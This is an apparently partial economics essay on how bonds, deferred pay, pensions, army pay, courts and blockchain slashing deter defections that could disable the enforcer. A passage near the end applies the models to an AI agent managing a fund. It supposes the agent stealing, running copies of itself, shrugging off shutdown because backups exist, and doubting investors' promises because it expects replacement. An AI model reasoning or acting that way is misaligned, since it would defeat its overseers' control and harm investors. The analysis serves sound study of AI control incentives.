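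Ritter and Taylor (1997), in *Economic Models of Employee Motivation*, show that the future premiums a worker would lose must be worth v/p, the same as the bond. Shapiro and Stiglitz's workers live forever, so they always have future premiums to lose. If the inspector never retired, a premium of $1,000 a year would be enough, because at 5 percent interest an endless stream of $1,000 payments is worth $20,000. Under Becker and Stigler's scheme, the city also paid the inspector $1,000 a year, but as interest on a bond he had posted himself.

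The premiums stop when the inspector retires. Suppose the city pays him $5,000 a year above his outside wage, and interest is zero. If the city catches him, he keeps the current year's pay but loses the premiums for later years. The last column adds a $20,000 payment that he receives at retirement only if he has a clean record.

| Full years left after this one | Future premiums at risk | Average loss from a year of bribery | Average loss with $20,000 due at retirement |
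|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $25,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 | $5,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |

Since bribery brings in $2,000 a year, the premium alone no longer deters the inspector in the last four years of his career. If he plans to take bribes in those years, he also risks losing the later bribes, but with three years left this raises his average loss to only about $1,900. Officials seem to take future bribes into account. Olken describes a study by Niehaus and Sukhtankar of an Indian public employment program, in which theft from one kind of project fell when stealing from another kind became more lucrative.

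The inspector has reason to stay honest even in his final year because he has yet to receive $20,000. Ritter and Taylor point out that a pension can provide this incentive as long as the employer can still withdraw it at the last minute. If the city must pay the pension whatever it discovers in his last week, the figures in the final column become the same as those in the column beside it.

### Pay that rises with age

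Edward Lazear argued in 1979 and 1981 that many employers already collect bonds through their pay scales. They pay young workers less than those workers produce and older workers more, so that pay and output balance over a whole career. The early underpayment acts as a bond, which the employer returns as high pay later.

Ritter and Taylor explain that Lazear's theory also accounts for mandatory retirement, which had puzzled economists. Older workers who earn more than they produce would like to stay on, so the employer needs a date on which the repayment stops. Most American employers can no longer force workers to retire, but they can design a pension that loses value if a worker stays past a certain age. The theory also fits the finding that pay rises with seniority by more than productivity seems to explain. But rising pay doesn't keep workers honest in their last year unless the employer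 holds some of it back until after they leave.

Deferred pay also leaves a gap at the start of a career. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, describe the pay an employer has withheld as a trust fund that the worker forfeits on dismissal. The fund starts empty, so if the city withholds $4,000 of the inspector's salary each year, it takes five years to reach $20,000, and until then he gains by taking bribes. Even if the city withheld his whole salary, this would take nearly five months. If the chance of catching him were 2 percent instead of 10, the fund would have to reach $100,000, which would take two years without pay. A steeper pay scale shortens the gap, but the employer can't eliminate it without charging workers for their jobs.

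Akerlof and Katz find that the employer often does best to promise v/p at retirement on top of a normal career's pay. Over thirty years, that adds $20,000 to the inspector's $1.5 million, so each year of honest work costs the city $50,667. If the city instead defers his entire salary, adds nothing and tolerates five useless months, each honest year costs $50,676. The extra payment saves only $9 a year because the calculation follows Akerlof and Katz in assuming that a cheating worker produces nothing. An inspector who approves unsafe buildings does much more damage than that, which strengthens the case for the payment. The case is weaker if beginners produce little anyway, or if workers would give up more than v/p to avoid the disgrace of dismissal.

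Employers can also supervise recruits closely and relax supervision as the fund grows, or start them in jobs where there is little to steal. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, work out the cheapest way to pay impatient workers, who value early pay more than their employer does. The employer pays a yearly premium equal to interest on v/p at the worker's discount rate, and v/p itself at retirement, where v is the yearly value to the worker of shirking (doing less work than the employer pays for) and p is the yearly rate at which the firm catches shirkers. This is Becker and Stigler's scheme without the entry payment. In one example, shirking is worth a fifth of a worker's pay and the firm catches shirkers at a rate of 20 percent a year. The worker then needs 10 percent more than the outside wage and a final payment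 of a full year's pay. Better detection reduces both amounts. If the firm has a 50 percent chance of catching a shirker within a month, the premium falls to 0.24 percent and the final payment to 2.4 percent of a year's pay.

### Why recruits don't pay for their jobs

Lorne Carmichael objected in 1985 that employers in efficiency-wage theory forgo money they could collect. If a job pays more than the alternatives, people will queue for it, and the employer could charge them a fee for the job. The fee would rise until the last person hired was no better off with the job than without it. The employer would have honest workers at the market price, and nobody would be unemployed against their will.

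However, employers hardly ever charge such fees. Akerlof and Katz note that when the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants between $250 and $1,000 for their course in 1986, it was unusual enough to be reported in the newspaper. According to Ritter and Taylor, Carmichael himself wrote in 1989 that he knew of no labor market, past or present, where explicit bonds had been widespread.

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) infers from employers' spending on detection that something limits the size of bonds. Without a limit, an employer could save money by halving the probability of detection, p, and doubling the bond, and could repeat this until it spent nothing on detection. Yet in 1983 about 7 percent of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors. Bank of America spent about $1 million a year monitoring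 the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. Supervisors also organize work, so their numbers overstate the spending on detection, but outside audits and routine checks of every expense claim are harder to attribute to another purpose. The paper also concludes that the limit on bonds gives employers a reason to pay efficiency wages.

Employers rarely take whatever money recruits have as a bond, or pay them nothing for the first few months. They would do one or the other if the only obstacle to a $20,000 bond were that recruits don't have the money and can't borrow it.

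Employers may also be unable to convince recruits that they will return their bonds. An employer that holds a $20,000 bond can profit by accusing an honest worker. Olken gives this as the reason a state shouldn't cut audits to almost nothing and charge an enormous entry fee. Dickens and colleagues explain that sending forfeited bonds to charity doesn't remove the danger, because the employer can still threaten to have the bond forfeited unless the worker accepts lower pay.

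An employer's concern for its reputation gives workers some protection against having their bonds seized, but Arvan and Esfahani (1993), in *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, show that this protection is limited. Suppose a firm's future profits from honest dealing are worth $5 million. Seizing $20,000 bonds from 100 workers would bring in $2 million, less than the firm would lose, but seizing them from 300 workers would bring in $6 million. The gain from cheating rises with every hire, while the value of honest business has an upper limit, and a firm that intends to cheat can invent jobs that cost almost nothing to set up. A court could order repayment, but the firm may have spent the money by then. Bonds would become workable again if the firm could commit itself to a limited number of employees.

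Dickens and colleagues doubt that the main obstacle to bonds is workers' fear that the employer will cheat them. If it were, large, established firms with reputations to protect could collect bonds and pay less than small firms do. Instead, they pay more. But Arvan and Esfahani's reasoning implies that a large workforce is itself a reason for workers to distrust a firm.

The law also limits the use of bonds. English and American courts refuse to enforce contract terms that impose a penalty well above the actual loss, but with a one-in-ten chance of detection, a bond has to be ten times the gain to deter cheating. Courts don't treat dismissal as such a penalty, even when it costs a worker years of seniority pay. But there are few labor cases testing the penalty rule, which suggests that it seldom constrains employers. Dickens and colleagues suspect that resentment matters most. Honest workers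 take a demand for a bond as a sign that their employer distrusts them, and managers are reluctant to impose a punishment that looks out of proportion to the offense.

Dickens and colleagues also answer Carmichael. People queue for minimum-wage jobs, but by his logic they shouldn't, because employers would recover the extra pay by offering worse conditions or less training. Selling jobs would also make vacancies harder to fill and might damage workers' goodwill towards their employer. Dickens and colleagues accept that none of this proves that firms pay efficiency wages. Carmichael was right that the theory needs to explain the missing bonds, and economists now have several plausible explanations but little evidence to choose between them.

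### Retained payments and sureties

Bonds are normal in construction. The last-period problem there is that a builder who has collected most of the price would rather start another job than fix a leaking roof. The client typically pays in installments and keeps back a share of each, often 5 or 10 percent, until the builder finishes. Under many contracts, the client keeps part of this retention for some months longer, while any defects appear.

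On a $2 million building with 5 percent retention, the client holds $100,000 at the end. The builder will come back to make repairs that cost him $30,000, but if they would cost $150,000, he does better to walk away. Retention also builds up slowly, like Akerlof and Katz's trust fund. After the first $200,000 of work, the client holds only $10,000.

Clients on larger projects often ask for a performance bond from a surety, usually an insurer. The surety promises to pay the client or arrange for the work to be finished if the builder defaults. The bond covers losses only up to a limit, but it applies from the first day. If the surety pays, it can claim the money back from the builder, and often from the builder's owners personally, so the builder and owners still have something to lose.

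Using a surety also reduces the risk that the client will cheat. A client who holds a retention already has the money and can keep it by inventing defects, leaving the builder to sue. To collect from a surety, the client usually has to convince the surety or a court that the builder defaulted.

Banks buy similar protection against their own staff. The trade magazine Nebraska Banker describes bonds under which a bonding company repays a bank if an employee embezzles. An American rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), requires bonds for people who handle pension plan money to cover dishonest acts even if the employee gained nothing personally.

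These bonds protect the employer better than they deter the employee, who has put up no money. Cover for an employee ends once the bank learns of a past dishonest act, so a known thief will struggle to work in banking again. That threat deters a teller of sixty-four much less than a teller of thirty, which leaves prosecution and a claim for the stolen money to deter the older teller.

### Do threatened pensions reduce misconduct?

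A pension the employer can cancel is the nearest common equivalent to Becker and Stigler's returned bond. The State of New Jersey's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a report on the police and firefighters' pension system, quotes a New Jersey court's 1969 holding that public pensions act as an "inducement to continued and faithful service." Private employers in the United States have less room to use pensions this way. Ritter and Taylor noted in 1997 that the law gave workers a permanent right to a traditional company pension after five years, whether or not they kept the job.

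According to the Reason Foundation's *What happens to taxpayer funded pensions when public officials are convicted*, 30 states have laws that allow a convicted public employee's pension to be reduced or taken. Only 15 of those states apply them to any felony connected with misconduct on the job. Randazzo and Shaw's *Which States Have Laws that Allow for Police Pension Forfeiture?* counts 23 state laws that cover police officers.

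A pension can remain subject to forfeiture long after an employee's misconduct begins. Rough Notes' *Embezzlement Doesn't Pay* describes a California city employee named Estrada who was convicted in 2017 of a felony that began in 2007. The state pension system then declared part of her accrued pension forfeit. It returned the contributions she had made during the forfeiture period, so she had less at risk than the full value of her pension.

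Other employees keep their pensions by retiring before they can be fired. John Beale, a senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, skipped work for a total of two and a half years while claiming to be a secret agent. *These 5 Horrible Bureaucrats Beat the Clock and Kept Their Pensions*, an article from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that he retired in 2011 before the agency could fire him. He went to prison but kept his full pension.

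Evidence on whether forfeiture laws deter misconduct is thin. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, found lower rates of police misconduct in states with stronger forfeiture laws, but they call their evidence "admittedly casual." States that punish corrupt officers severely probably differ in other ways, such as how they recruit and supervise police.

The timing of police crime doesn't settle the question either. In *Late-Stage Police Crime*, Stinson, Liederbach and Freiburger used news reports to collect 2,119 criminal cases against American officers arrested between 2005 and 2007. Among the 1,434 cases with a known length of service, arrests peaked in the fourth year and then declined, with later spikes, including one at year 18. Officers with at least 18 years of service accounted for 17 percent of the cases. They were more likely than junior officers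 to have committed crimes for profit, and their cases more often ended in resignation. Those differences would fit both a last-period problem and an effort to save a pension. But the researchers' summary doesn't give the number of officers at each length of service, so it can't show whether the risk of offending rises near retirement.

There is better evidence that the value of a job deters corruption under the right conditions. Olken's lecture covers a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of public hospitals in Buenos Aires. The study compared the prices the hospitals paid for identical supplies before and during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell by about 15 percent in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, and were still about 10 percent below their old level after monitoring eased. The pay of the hospitals' purchasing officers made a clear difference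 only in the later phase, when prices fell by about another 2.5 percent for each 10 percent by which an officer's pay exceeded his likely outside wage. This is what the condition pB ≥ v would predict, because even a well-paid job deters nobody when p is close to zero, while a poorly paid job is enough to deter corruption when p is very high.

All these arrangements need an employer, surety or court that can still enforce the terms after the worker defects. A corrupt inspector, for example, can't close the city's pension office. When a worker does have that kind of power, deferred pay is especially vulnerable, because a pension is usually a promise by the employer or a fund the employer controls, whereas a custodian holds a bond separately. If the worker takes control of the employer, he can decide what to pay himself, though if he bankrupts it instead, he may lose his pension along with everyone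 else's.

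## How have governments paid soldiers who could overthrow them?

A coup is the clearest human example of a disabling defection. A soldier who joins one risks his salary, his pension and perhaps his life, but he loses them only if the coup fails. If it succeeds, the plotters control the treasury that pays the pensions and the courts that would have tried them. A stronger army is more likely to escape punishment, but a government may need one for other reasons. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, Besley and Robinson (2010) studied how civilian rulers handle this problem when they know that building up the army may lead to a coup.

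### Paying the army or keeping it small

According to *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie 2014), the ruler in Besley and Robinson's two-period model pays soldiers an efficiency wage if he can commit to paying it in both periods. If he can't, he prevents a coup by keeping the army small. In the bond formula, higher pay raises V, the value of staying loyal, and a smaller army lowers s, the chance that a coup succeeds.

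Amegashie mentions another model, by the economists Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, in which a ruler who keeps his army small lets a rebellion drag on. A ruler could also build a strong army, pay it nothing extra and accept the risk of a coup. *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) compares this option with the safer ones.

### Why soldiers may not believe a promise

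In their model, a rich elite rules and needs an army to keep the poorer majority out of power. If the soldiers attempt a coup and win, they rule permanently, tax as much as they can and keep the proceeds. If they lose, a democracy takes over and disbands the army, and the soldiers go back to ordinary work.

Suppose a soldier would earn $30,000 a year under a military dictatorship and $10,000 as a civilian in a democracy, and values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A dictatorship that starts next year is then worth $180,000 more to him than civilian life. This prize, W, is nine times the yearly difference in income.

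The elite needs the army for as long as it rules, so soldiers can expect their pay to continue. A new democracy inherits this army but has no use for a force built to repress its own voters. Disbanding it takes a year, and the soldiers know this will happen, so the government can buy their loyalty only with this year's pay. The table shows what each government must offer per soldier, using Acemoglu and colleagues' formulas.

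| Coup's chance of success | Yearly pay from the elite | One year's pay from a new democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10,800 | $18,000 |
| 0.3 | $14,400 | $54,000 |
| 0.5 | $18,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 | $27,000 | $180,000 |

Neither government can raise more than $30,000 a year per soldier, the most a dictatorship could collect in taxes. The elite can always afford to keep the army loyal, because even soldiers who are sure to win would accept slightly less than $30,000 to avoid going unpaid in the year of the coup. The new democracy can't pay soldiers enough to stay loyal once a coup's chance of success passes one in six, so they attempt one.

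Both sides would do better with a deal. At even odds, a permanent $18,000 a year would satisfy the soldiers, and the voters would avoid the disruption of a coup and the risk of dictatorship. But the soldiers don't believe the offer, because they would have no way to punish a broken promise once the army was gone. From their point of view, disbanding the army is a disabling defection by the government. The result doesn't change when Acemoglu and colleagues allow everyone to respond to the whole history of the game, which might have supported an unwritten bargain.

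A foreign enemy can make the promise more believable, because the democracy will still need its army next year. Acemoglu and colleagues find that democracy is then more likely to survive. In McMahon and Slantchev's model (*The Guardianship Dilemma*, 2015), rulers who know how severe a threat is can always keep the army loyal by combining benefits that make loyalty more valuable with constraints that make the army less able to fight.

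Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their theory with Central America. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and became the most stable democracy in Latin America. In Guatemala and El Salvador, armies that the elites had created for repression grew strong enough to set up their own dictatorships in the 1950s. The comparison fits the model but can't isolate the effect of the army, because Costa Rica also had more small farms and less inequality. In the model, inequality itself makes a coup against a new democracy more likely, since soldiers have more to gain from ruling and worse prospects as civilians. Oil or minerals also increase the gains from ruling and make democracies more likely to fall.

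In the basic model, the elite never builds an army and then leaves it unpaid, because it would do better to allow democracy at once than to risk a coup. That changes when coups are possible only in some years and the elite has to set soldiers' pay before it knows which. Paying for loyalty every year may then cost more than it is worth. If the years when coups are possible are neither very rare nor very common, and the army is not very good at repression, the elite pays the soldiers nothing and risks a coup.

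### What a pension would have to be worth

The wages in the table count as continuation value, because in the model soldiers who attempt a coup stop receiving them whether it succeeds or fails. A pension is closer to a bond, because soldiers lose it only if the coup fails.

This example assumes, for illustration, that a coup has an even chance of success. If W is $180,000 and there is no continuation value, the bond formula gives a pension worth $180,000 per soldier, twice the wage that would have the same effect. For an army of 20,000, the total is $3.6 billion, or six times the most the government could raise in a year. If the chance of success is 0.8, the pension rises to $720,000 per soldier and the total to $14.4 billion, or 24 times that annual maximum.

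The share of past coup attempts that succeeded is an unreliable guide to s for any particular army. Plotters wait until their chances look good, which raises the recorded rate. Governments also try hardest to pay off or break up the armies most likely to win, so those armies never appear in the record.

Punishment can replace some of the money. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that failed plotters return to civilian work without any further penalty, but a real government may imprison or execute them. If L is how bad the punishment is for the soldier, in dollars, he stays loyal when

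(1 − s)(B + L) ≥ sW.

An officer who considers execution as bad as losing $5 million needs no pension to stay loyal until his chance of success, s, passes about 97 percent. Unlike a bond, the penalty L doesn't depend on what he owns, so even a poor soldier can face a very large one. But the threat deters less as s approaches 1, just as a bond does, and it does little to restrain an officer who already expects to be arrested.

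In Amegashie's model, every coup succeeds, so only the value of loyalty matters. A coup leads to a democracy that pays the army less than an autocrat could, so the autocrat survives by paying more than the democracy would. This keeps the army from attacking him, but the army may still refuse to defend him. Amegashie points to Egypt in 2011, where the army probably would not have removed President Hosni Mubarak on its own but chose not to use force against the crowds that wanted him gone.

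### Competent ministers are more dangerous

A ruler has similar reasons to worry about the people closest to him. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a dictator who must choose between competence and loyalty, because a more competent minister is better placed to betray him. For instance, a minister who is good at judging conspiracies knows which to expose and which to join.

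The bond formula shows how this can make a mediocre minister the better choice. Suppose control of the state is worth $100 million to a minister. A mediocre minister earns the ruler $5 million a year and would have a 20 percent chance of overthrowing him if he tried. A brilliant one earns the ruler $10 million a year and would have a 60 percent chance. With no continuation value, the mediocre minister must post a bond of $25 million and the brilliant one $150 million. If the ruler pays them 5 percent a year for tying up that money, he nets $3.75 million a year from the mediocre minister and $2.5 million from the brilliant one.

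These figures are invented, and the theory doesn't supply better ones. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their work a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates. The political scientist Gehlbach describes a later model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him through a palace or military coup.

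### A court that can remove the ruler

The new democracy failed to keep its soldiers loyal because they had no way to hold it to its promises. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a ruler can solve this problem by giving his supporters the means to overthrow him.

Myerson imagines an island whose ruler must defeat a challenger from time to time. To win, he needs captains who will fight for him in return for a share of the revenue afterward. But once he has won, he doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted to keep their share.

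In Myerson's numerical example, with the amounts read as millions of dollars, the island yields $90 million a year and a challenger arrives about every five years. Fighting costs each captain $5 million. If the ruler and his rivals each have 30 captains, each side has an even chance, and a captain will fight only if he expects at least $2.5 million a year after a victory. Paying all 30 captains that amount costs $75 million a year and leaves the ruler $15 million. Allowing for the delay and the risk of losing later battles, that income is worth $100 million to him. If he cheats all the captains, he keeps the full $90 million a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth $360 million.

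Whether captains can trust a ruler to pay them depends on how they can respond if he cheats. Under an absolute ruler, the captains don't communicate, so only a captain who has been cheated withdraws his support. An absolute ruler can't credibly recruit anyone if his rivals have more than about 12 captains. If the captains meet at a court, they soon learn of any betrayal, perhaps just by noticing that a colleague is missing. But if they can only desert the ruler when the next challenger arrives, he still can't credibly recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 16 captains, because he could cheat his captains and keep all the revenue until then.

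A strong court can depose the ruler at once if he cheats his captains, so cheating earns him nothing. He therefore prefers the $100 million from honest rule, and his captains have reason to believe him. In effect, the ruler posts his office as a bond and the court enforces it. Myerson concludes that competition for power favors leaders who accept such a court, because those who don't can't raise enough support to win.

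But captains who can remove a ruler for cheating them could also threaten to remove him unless he pays them more. Myerson answers that each captain wants to support the ruler as long as he expects the others to do so, and they may share an understanding that only a broken promise justifies desertion. The payments themselves do not guarantee that understanding. If the captains insist on equal shares, the ruler becomes one oligarch among several. Because every newcomer would then take a full share, they would want only 22 members against a rival with 30 captains, and the smaller force would be more likely to lose.

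### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Soldiers must coordinate to overthrow a government, and an officer who rebels alone will probably fail. In Myerson's example, a leader's supporters face the same problem. Nobody should join a leader who can expect six or fewer captains against a rival with 30, even if he promises them the entire revenue. A government can make a coup harder by keeping commanders apart or encouraging them to distrust one another.

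The models of army pay leave out the protection a government gets from soldiers' difficulty in acting together. Amegashie notes that his own model, like those of Besley and Robinson and of Acemoglu and colleagues, assumes that soldiers have already solved this problem. The models therefore fit a single AI agent, such as the manager of the $100 million fund, better than they fit an army. The agent needs no allies if it can carry out the whole theft itself, and if it does need help, it might run copies of itself, whose behavior it could probably predict better than one officer can predict another's. Copying would also weaken the remedy of keeping the army small, because investors may not control the number of copies the way a government controls the number of soldiers it recruits.

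Soldiers also have lives to lose. Shutting down an AI agent may be a much weaker threat than executing an officer, especially if the agent can be restored from a backup or another copy would carry on with the same goals. For such an agent, L could be close to zero, and the investors would have to rely on the bond and future fees.

Investors, like governments, can have difficulty making believable promises. Suppose the investors offer the agent $20 million in future fees, but the agent expects them to replace it with a newer system as soon as they can. Like the soldiers in the new democracy, it does not believe the promise, so the fees do nothing to deter it from stealing. If its theft has an even chance of success, the investors need a bond of $100 million instead of $60 million.

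## Can a large enough attacker escape a blockchain's penalties?

In many blockchains, the participants who post bonds also run the system that confiscates them, so a large enough group of participants might be able to block its own punishment. A government's courts and treasury, by contrast, are separate from its army until a coup succeeds.

A blockchain's users must agree on the order of transactions. Suppose Carol pays a car dealer with her only coin, drives away, and then gets part of the network to accept a different history, in which she had sent that coin to a friend. Programmers call this double-spending. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators lock up, or stake, coins and vote on which transactions come next. Validators with more coins staked have more votes. Bitcoin instead uses proof of work, which gives influence to whoever has the most computing power. Ethereum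 switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022, and anyone running a validator there must stake at least 32 ether, Ethereum's own coin.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of a common voting method called Tendermint, describes how the same locked coins determine both a validator's voting power and what it can lose. The fund manager's bond in the earlier example could only deter, but a validator that adds to its stake also gains votes. With enough votes it can interfere with the penalty, so B and s rise together in the bond formula.

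### Contradictory votes

Ethereum treats a block of transactions as final, roughly speaking, once more than two-thirds of the stake has voted for it. Suppose there are 90 validators with equal stakes, so a block needs at least 61 votes. If two conflicting blocks each get 61 votes, the total is 122, so at least 32 validators must have voted for both. In general, two conflicting blocks can both become final only if more than a third of the stake signs contradictory votes.

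He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, describe the three offenses for which Ethereum slashes a validator. The first is proposing two conflicting blocks, and the second is voting for two different blocks in the same turn. The third is a "surround vote". Some votes link one checkpoint in the ledger to a later one, and a validator commits this offense when one of its links encloses another, as when it links checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 2 and then checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 3. Validators sign every vote, so a contradictory pair is evidence that anyone can check.

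The two votes lead to a penalty only if somebody notices them, a validator proposing a block includes them, and the other validators accept that block. Most economic models of contracts, as He and Li point out, assume a court that enforces the terms perfectly, but a blockchain has no such court. Its penalties take effect only if the validators vote properly, and the threat of those penalties is supposed to make them do so.

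### Hurting the attacker without hurting everyone

Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, argued that someone with most of the network's computing power would do better to follow the rules, because fraud would undermine the value of the attacker's own coins. Supporters of Bitcoin later added that the community could respond to an attack by changing the calculation that miners perform. Miners now use machines that can do only one kind of calculation, so this change would make the attacker's machines worthless.

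In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) call such penalties "scorched earth", because honest owners of coins or machines lose as much as the attacker. They add that there is little evidence that double-spending makes prices crash.

The threat of a price collapse also does little to deter any one validator. If an outsider offers validators a small bribe to join an attack, each can reason that its own choice won't affect the price, and take the money. Slashing changes this because the penalty depends on the validator's own vote. In the model in *STAKESURE* (2024), a validator that takes a bribe loses its stake if the attack fails, while one that refuses keeps its stake even if the attack succeeds. Bribing a third of the validators therefore costs far more with slashing than without it.

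Budish and colleagues call a ledger "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC, if it always punishes attackers and spares everyone else. They hold the prices of coins and machines fixed, to separate the penalty from a crash, and compare what each side has invested with what it can recover. Honest participants must always be able to recover everything. After any attack that makes honest participants accept conflicting histories, the attackers must at some point be unable to recover everything they still have invested. If honest validators have staked $60 million and attackers $40 million, the honest validators must be able to recover their $60 million, and the attackers must end up with less than $40 million.

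The definition focuses on what happens after an attack because carrying one out can be cheap. In earlier work, Budish reasoned that validators join a network until their rewards barely cover the cost of tying up their coins, and that an attacker bears this cost only while the attack lasts. Suppose validators have staked $100 billion and earn 3 percent a year. An attacker who stakes another $100 billion for one day gives up about $8 million in returns. If it can then sell its coins at the old price, the attack costs it only that $8 million, although it needed $100 billion of capital. Slashing is supposed to make the attacker lose some of the capital itself.

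Budish and colleagues prove three results about when this is possible. The second and third rows of the table are based on the usual assumption that the ledger must keep working when the holders of just under a third of the stake misbehave.

| What the ledger can rely on | Share at which attackers can escape a targeted penalty |
|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest participants may be offline | One half |
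| Honest participants are online, but messages may be delayed without limit | One third |
| Honest participants are online, and delays have a known limit | Two thirds |

### Two histories that a newcomer can't tell apart

Bitcoin keeps confirming transactions no matter how many participants go offline. The first result applies to any ledger with this property, whether it uses proof of work or proof of stake.

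Suppose two groups, East and West, each hold half the coins, and East is dishonest. East stops communicating with West and runs the ledger in private, exactly as honest participants would if everyone in West had gone offline. The ledger has to keep working in that situation, so East's private version confirms Carol's payment to her friend. West, hearing nothing from East, confirms her payment to the car dealer. Once Carol has the car, East publishes all its messages. Someone who then joins the network finds two complete histories, each backed by the holders of half the coins. Nobody has signed contradictory votes, because East's members voted only in their own history.

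Now suppose that West is dishonest and East is honest. West works in private and publishes late, and the newcomer ends up with exactly the same messages as before. A rule that confiscates East's coins when East is guilty will therefore also confiscate them when East is innocent. In both cases, the honest group's members know that the other group's messages arrived late, but they can't prove it. The ledger must either leave some attackers unpunished or sometimes punish honest participants, and either outcome violates the definition.

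As long as messages arrive on time, attackers with less than half of the resources can't force two histories on a ledger like Bitcoin. But attackers large enough to succeed are also large enough to avoid a targeted penalty.

A ledger avoids this problem if it requires votes from more than two-thirds of the stake to confirm anything, because East couldn't then have confirmed Carol's payment alone. But the ledger then stops when too many honest validators go offline. Ethereum therefore gradually drains the stakes of validators that don't vote, a penalty known as the inactivity leak. Budish and colleagues see the leak as a way to make it more realistic to assume that honest validators are online.

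### Selling before the evidence arrives

The second result assumes that honest validators are always online, but that the network may fail for an unknown length of time. Such a failure helps the attackers because they can sell their coins before honest validators compare the messages they have received.

Three groups now hold a third of the coins each. North and South are honest but can't reach each other. The dishonest group, Center, can talk to both, and it tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. North can't tell whether South has a broken connection or has deliberately gone silent. Because the ledger must keep working when a third of the validators go silent, North and Center confirm one set of transactions, while South and Center confirm another. One set includes Carol's payment to the dealer and the other her payment to the friend. Both include the sale of all of Center's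 coins.

When the network recovers, North and South can prove that Center's members signed contradictory votes, but they have no stake left to confiscate. Even a price collapse would come too late to hurt them. This result is harsher than the one about East and West, where a collapse could still have cost the attackers money.

The argument also works when message delays have a limit, if attackers can confirm a withdrawal and sell the withdrawn stake within that limit. If messages might take a week in an emergency and validators can withdraw in a day, a well-prepared attacker can escape slashing. Budish and colleagues use this to explain why Ethereum makes validators wait a long time to withdraw their stakes. The waiting period has to be as long as the longest delay the designers want to allow for, even if messages normally arrive within a second.

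### What a successful penalty requires

A ledger can slash an attacker only if there is proof of who broke the rules, the proof arrives before the attacker can sell, and honest validators agree on the new balances. There was no proof against East and West, and the proof against Center came too late. *Babylon* (2022) describes another case of late proof, in which people who withdrew their stakes long ago use their old voting keys to write an alternative history. Everyone may be able to see who did it, but there is no longer any stake to slash. To guard against this, Ethereum's software does not replace final blocks, and new users start from a recent checkpoint that they get from someone they trust.

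Budish and colleagues show in their third result that a ledger can meet all the requirements against attackers with less than two-thirds of the stake if honest validators are online and messages arrive within a known time limit. The limit can be days or weeks, long enough for people to phone one another if the network fails, and the ledger can still confirm transactions quickly when there is no emergency.

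The design adds a third round of voting to Tendermint, which has two for each block. Two rounds produce proof of guilt, but honest validators may not receive it promptly. The third ensures that they receive it before the guilty can withdraw their stakes. Honest validators then stop normal voting and use the older, slower Dolev–Strong protocol to agree on a new starting block that cancels the guilty stakes. A randomly or regularly chosen leader could be dishonest and wreck the attempt, so if one leader fails, another tries.

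Suppose attackers hold 60 of 100 coins. To finalize conflicting histories, they must sign contradictory votes with at least a third of all the coins. The ledger cancels those 33.3 coins, leaving the attackers with 26.7 and the honest validators with 40. The honest validators now have a majority of the remaining coins and can approve the new starting block. If the attackers had held two-thirds, each side would have 33.3 coins after the penalty, and the honest validators would not have a majority.

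Attackers in the example can also keep some of their coins. They need only a third of all coins for the fraud and can vote honestly with the rest. The ledger can't take those remaining coins without risking the coins of honest validators. Attackers with 40 percent of all coins therefore keep a sixth of their holdings, those with half keep a third, and those with 60 percent keep four-ninths. No ledger of this type can guarantee a larger penalty.

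Still, the attackers lose these coins even if the fraud succeeds, so a bond of sW − V is enough, as in the fund example. If the attackers hold less than two-thirds of the stake, honest validators are online and delays are limited, slashing penalizes a defection that might have disabled the enforcer just as it would an ordinary defection.

A ledger can raise the two-thirds limit by requiring more votes to confirm a block, but a smaller group can then halt it. For example, if the ledger only has to keep working when less than a quarter of the stake misbehaves, it can punish attackers who hold up to three-quarters.

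### Attacking again after a penalty

Attackers that keep some of their coins may be able to attack again. In *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) studied how many attacks can succeed when a ledger removes guilty participants after each one and restarts. Attackers who make up less than five-ninths of the participants can succeed at most once, and those who make up less than two-thirds can succeed at most twice.

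The five-ninths limit follows from the same arithmetic. Attackers who control five of nine equal participants lose three after the first fraud. They then control two of the remaining six, and that third is enough to attack again. If they start with slightly less than five-ninths, they end up with slightly less than a third and can't attack again.

A restart can also leave honest users with losses, even if the penalty takes coins only from the guilty. The recovery procedure cancels transactions that became final shortly before the attack came to light, going back up to twice the emergency message delay. If that delay is a week, a seller could lose a payment that became final twelve days earlier. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that some cancellation of this kind is unavoidable, and that without a limit on delays nobody can say in advance how far back it will reach.

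### Attackers that say nothing

All three of Budish and colleagues' results concern attackers that create conflicting histories. Attackers can instead halt the ledger by refusing to vote. *Vigil* (2026) notes that contradictory votes incriminate whoever signed them, but a missing vote doesn't prove dishonesty. The validator's internet connection may have failed.

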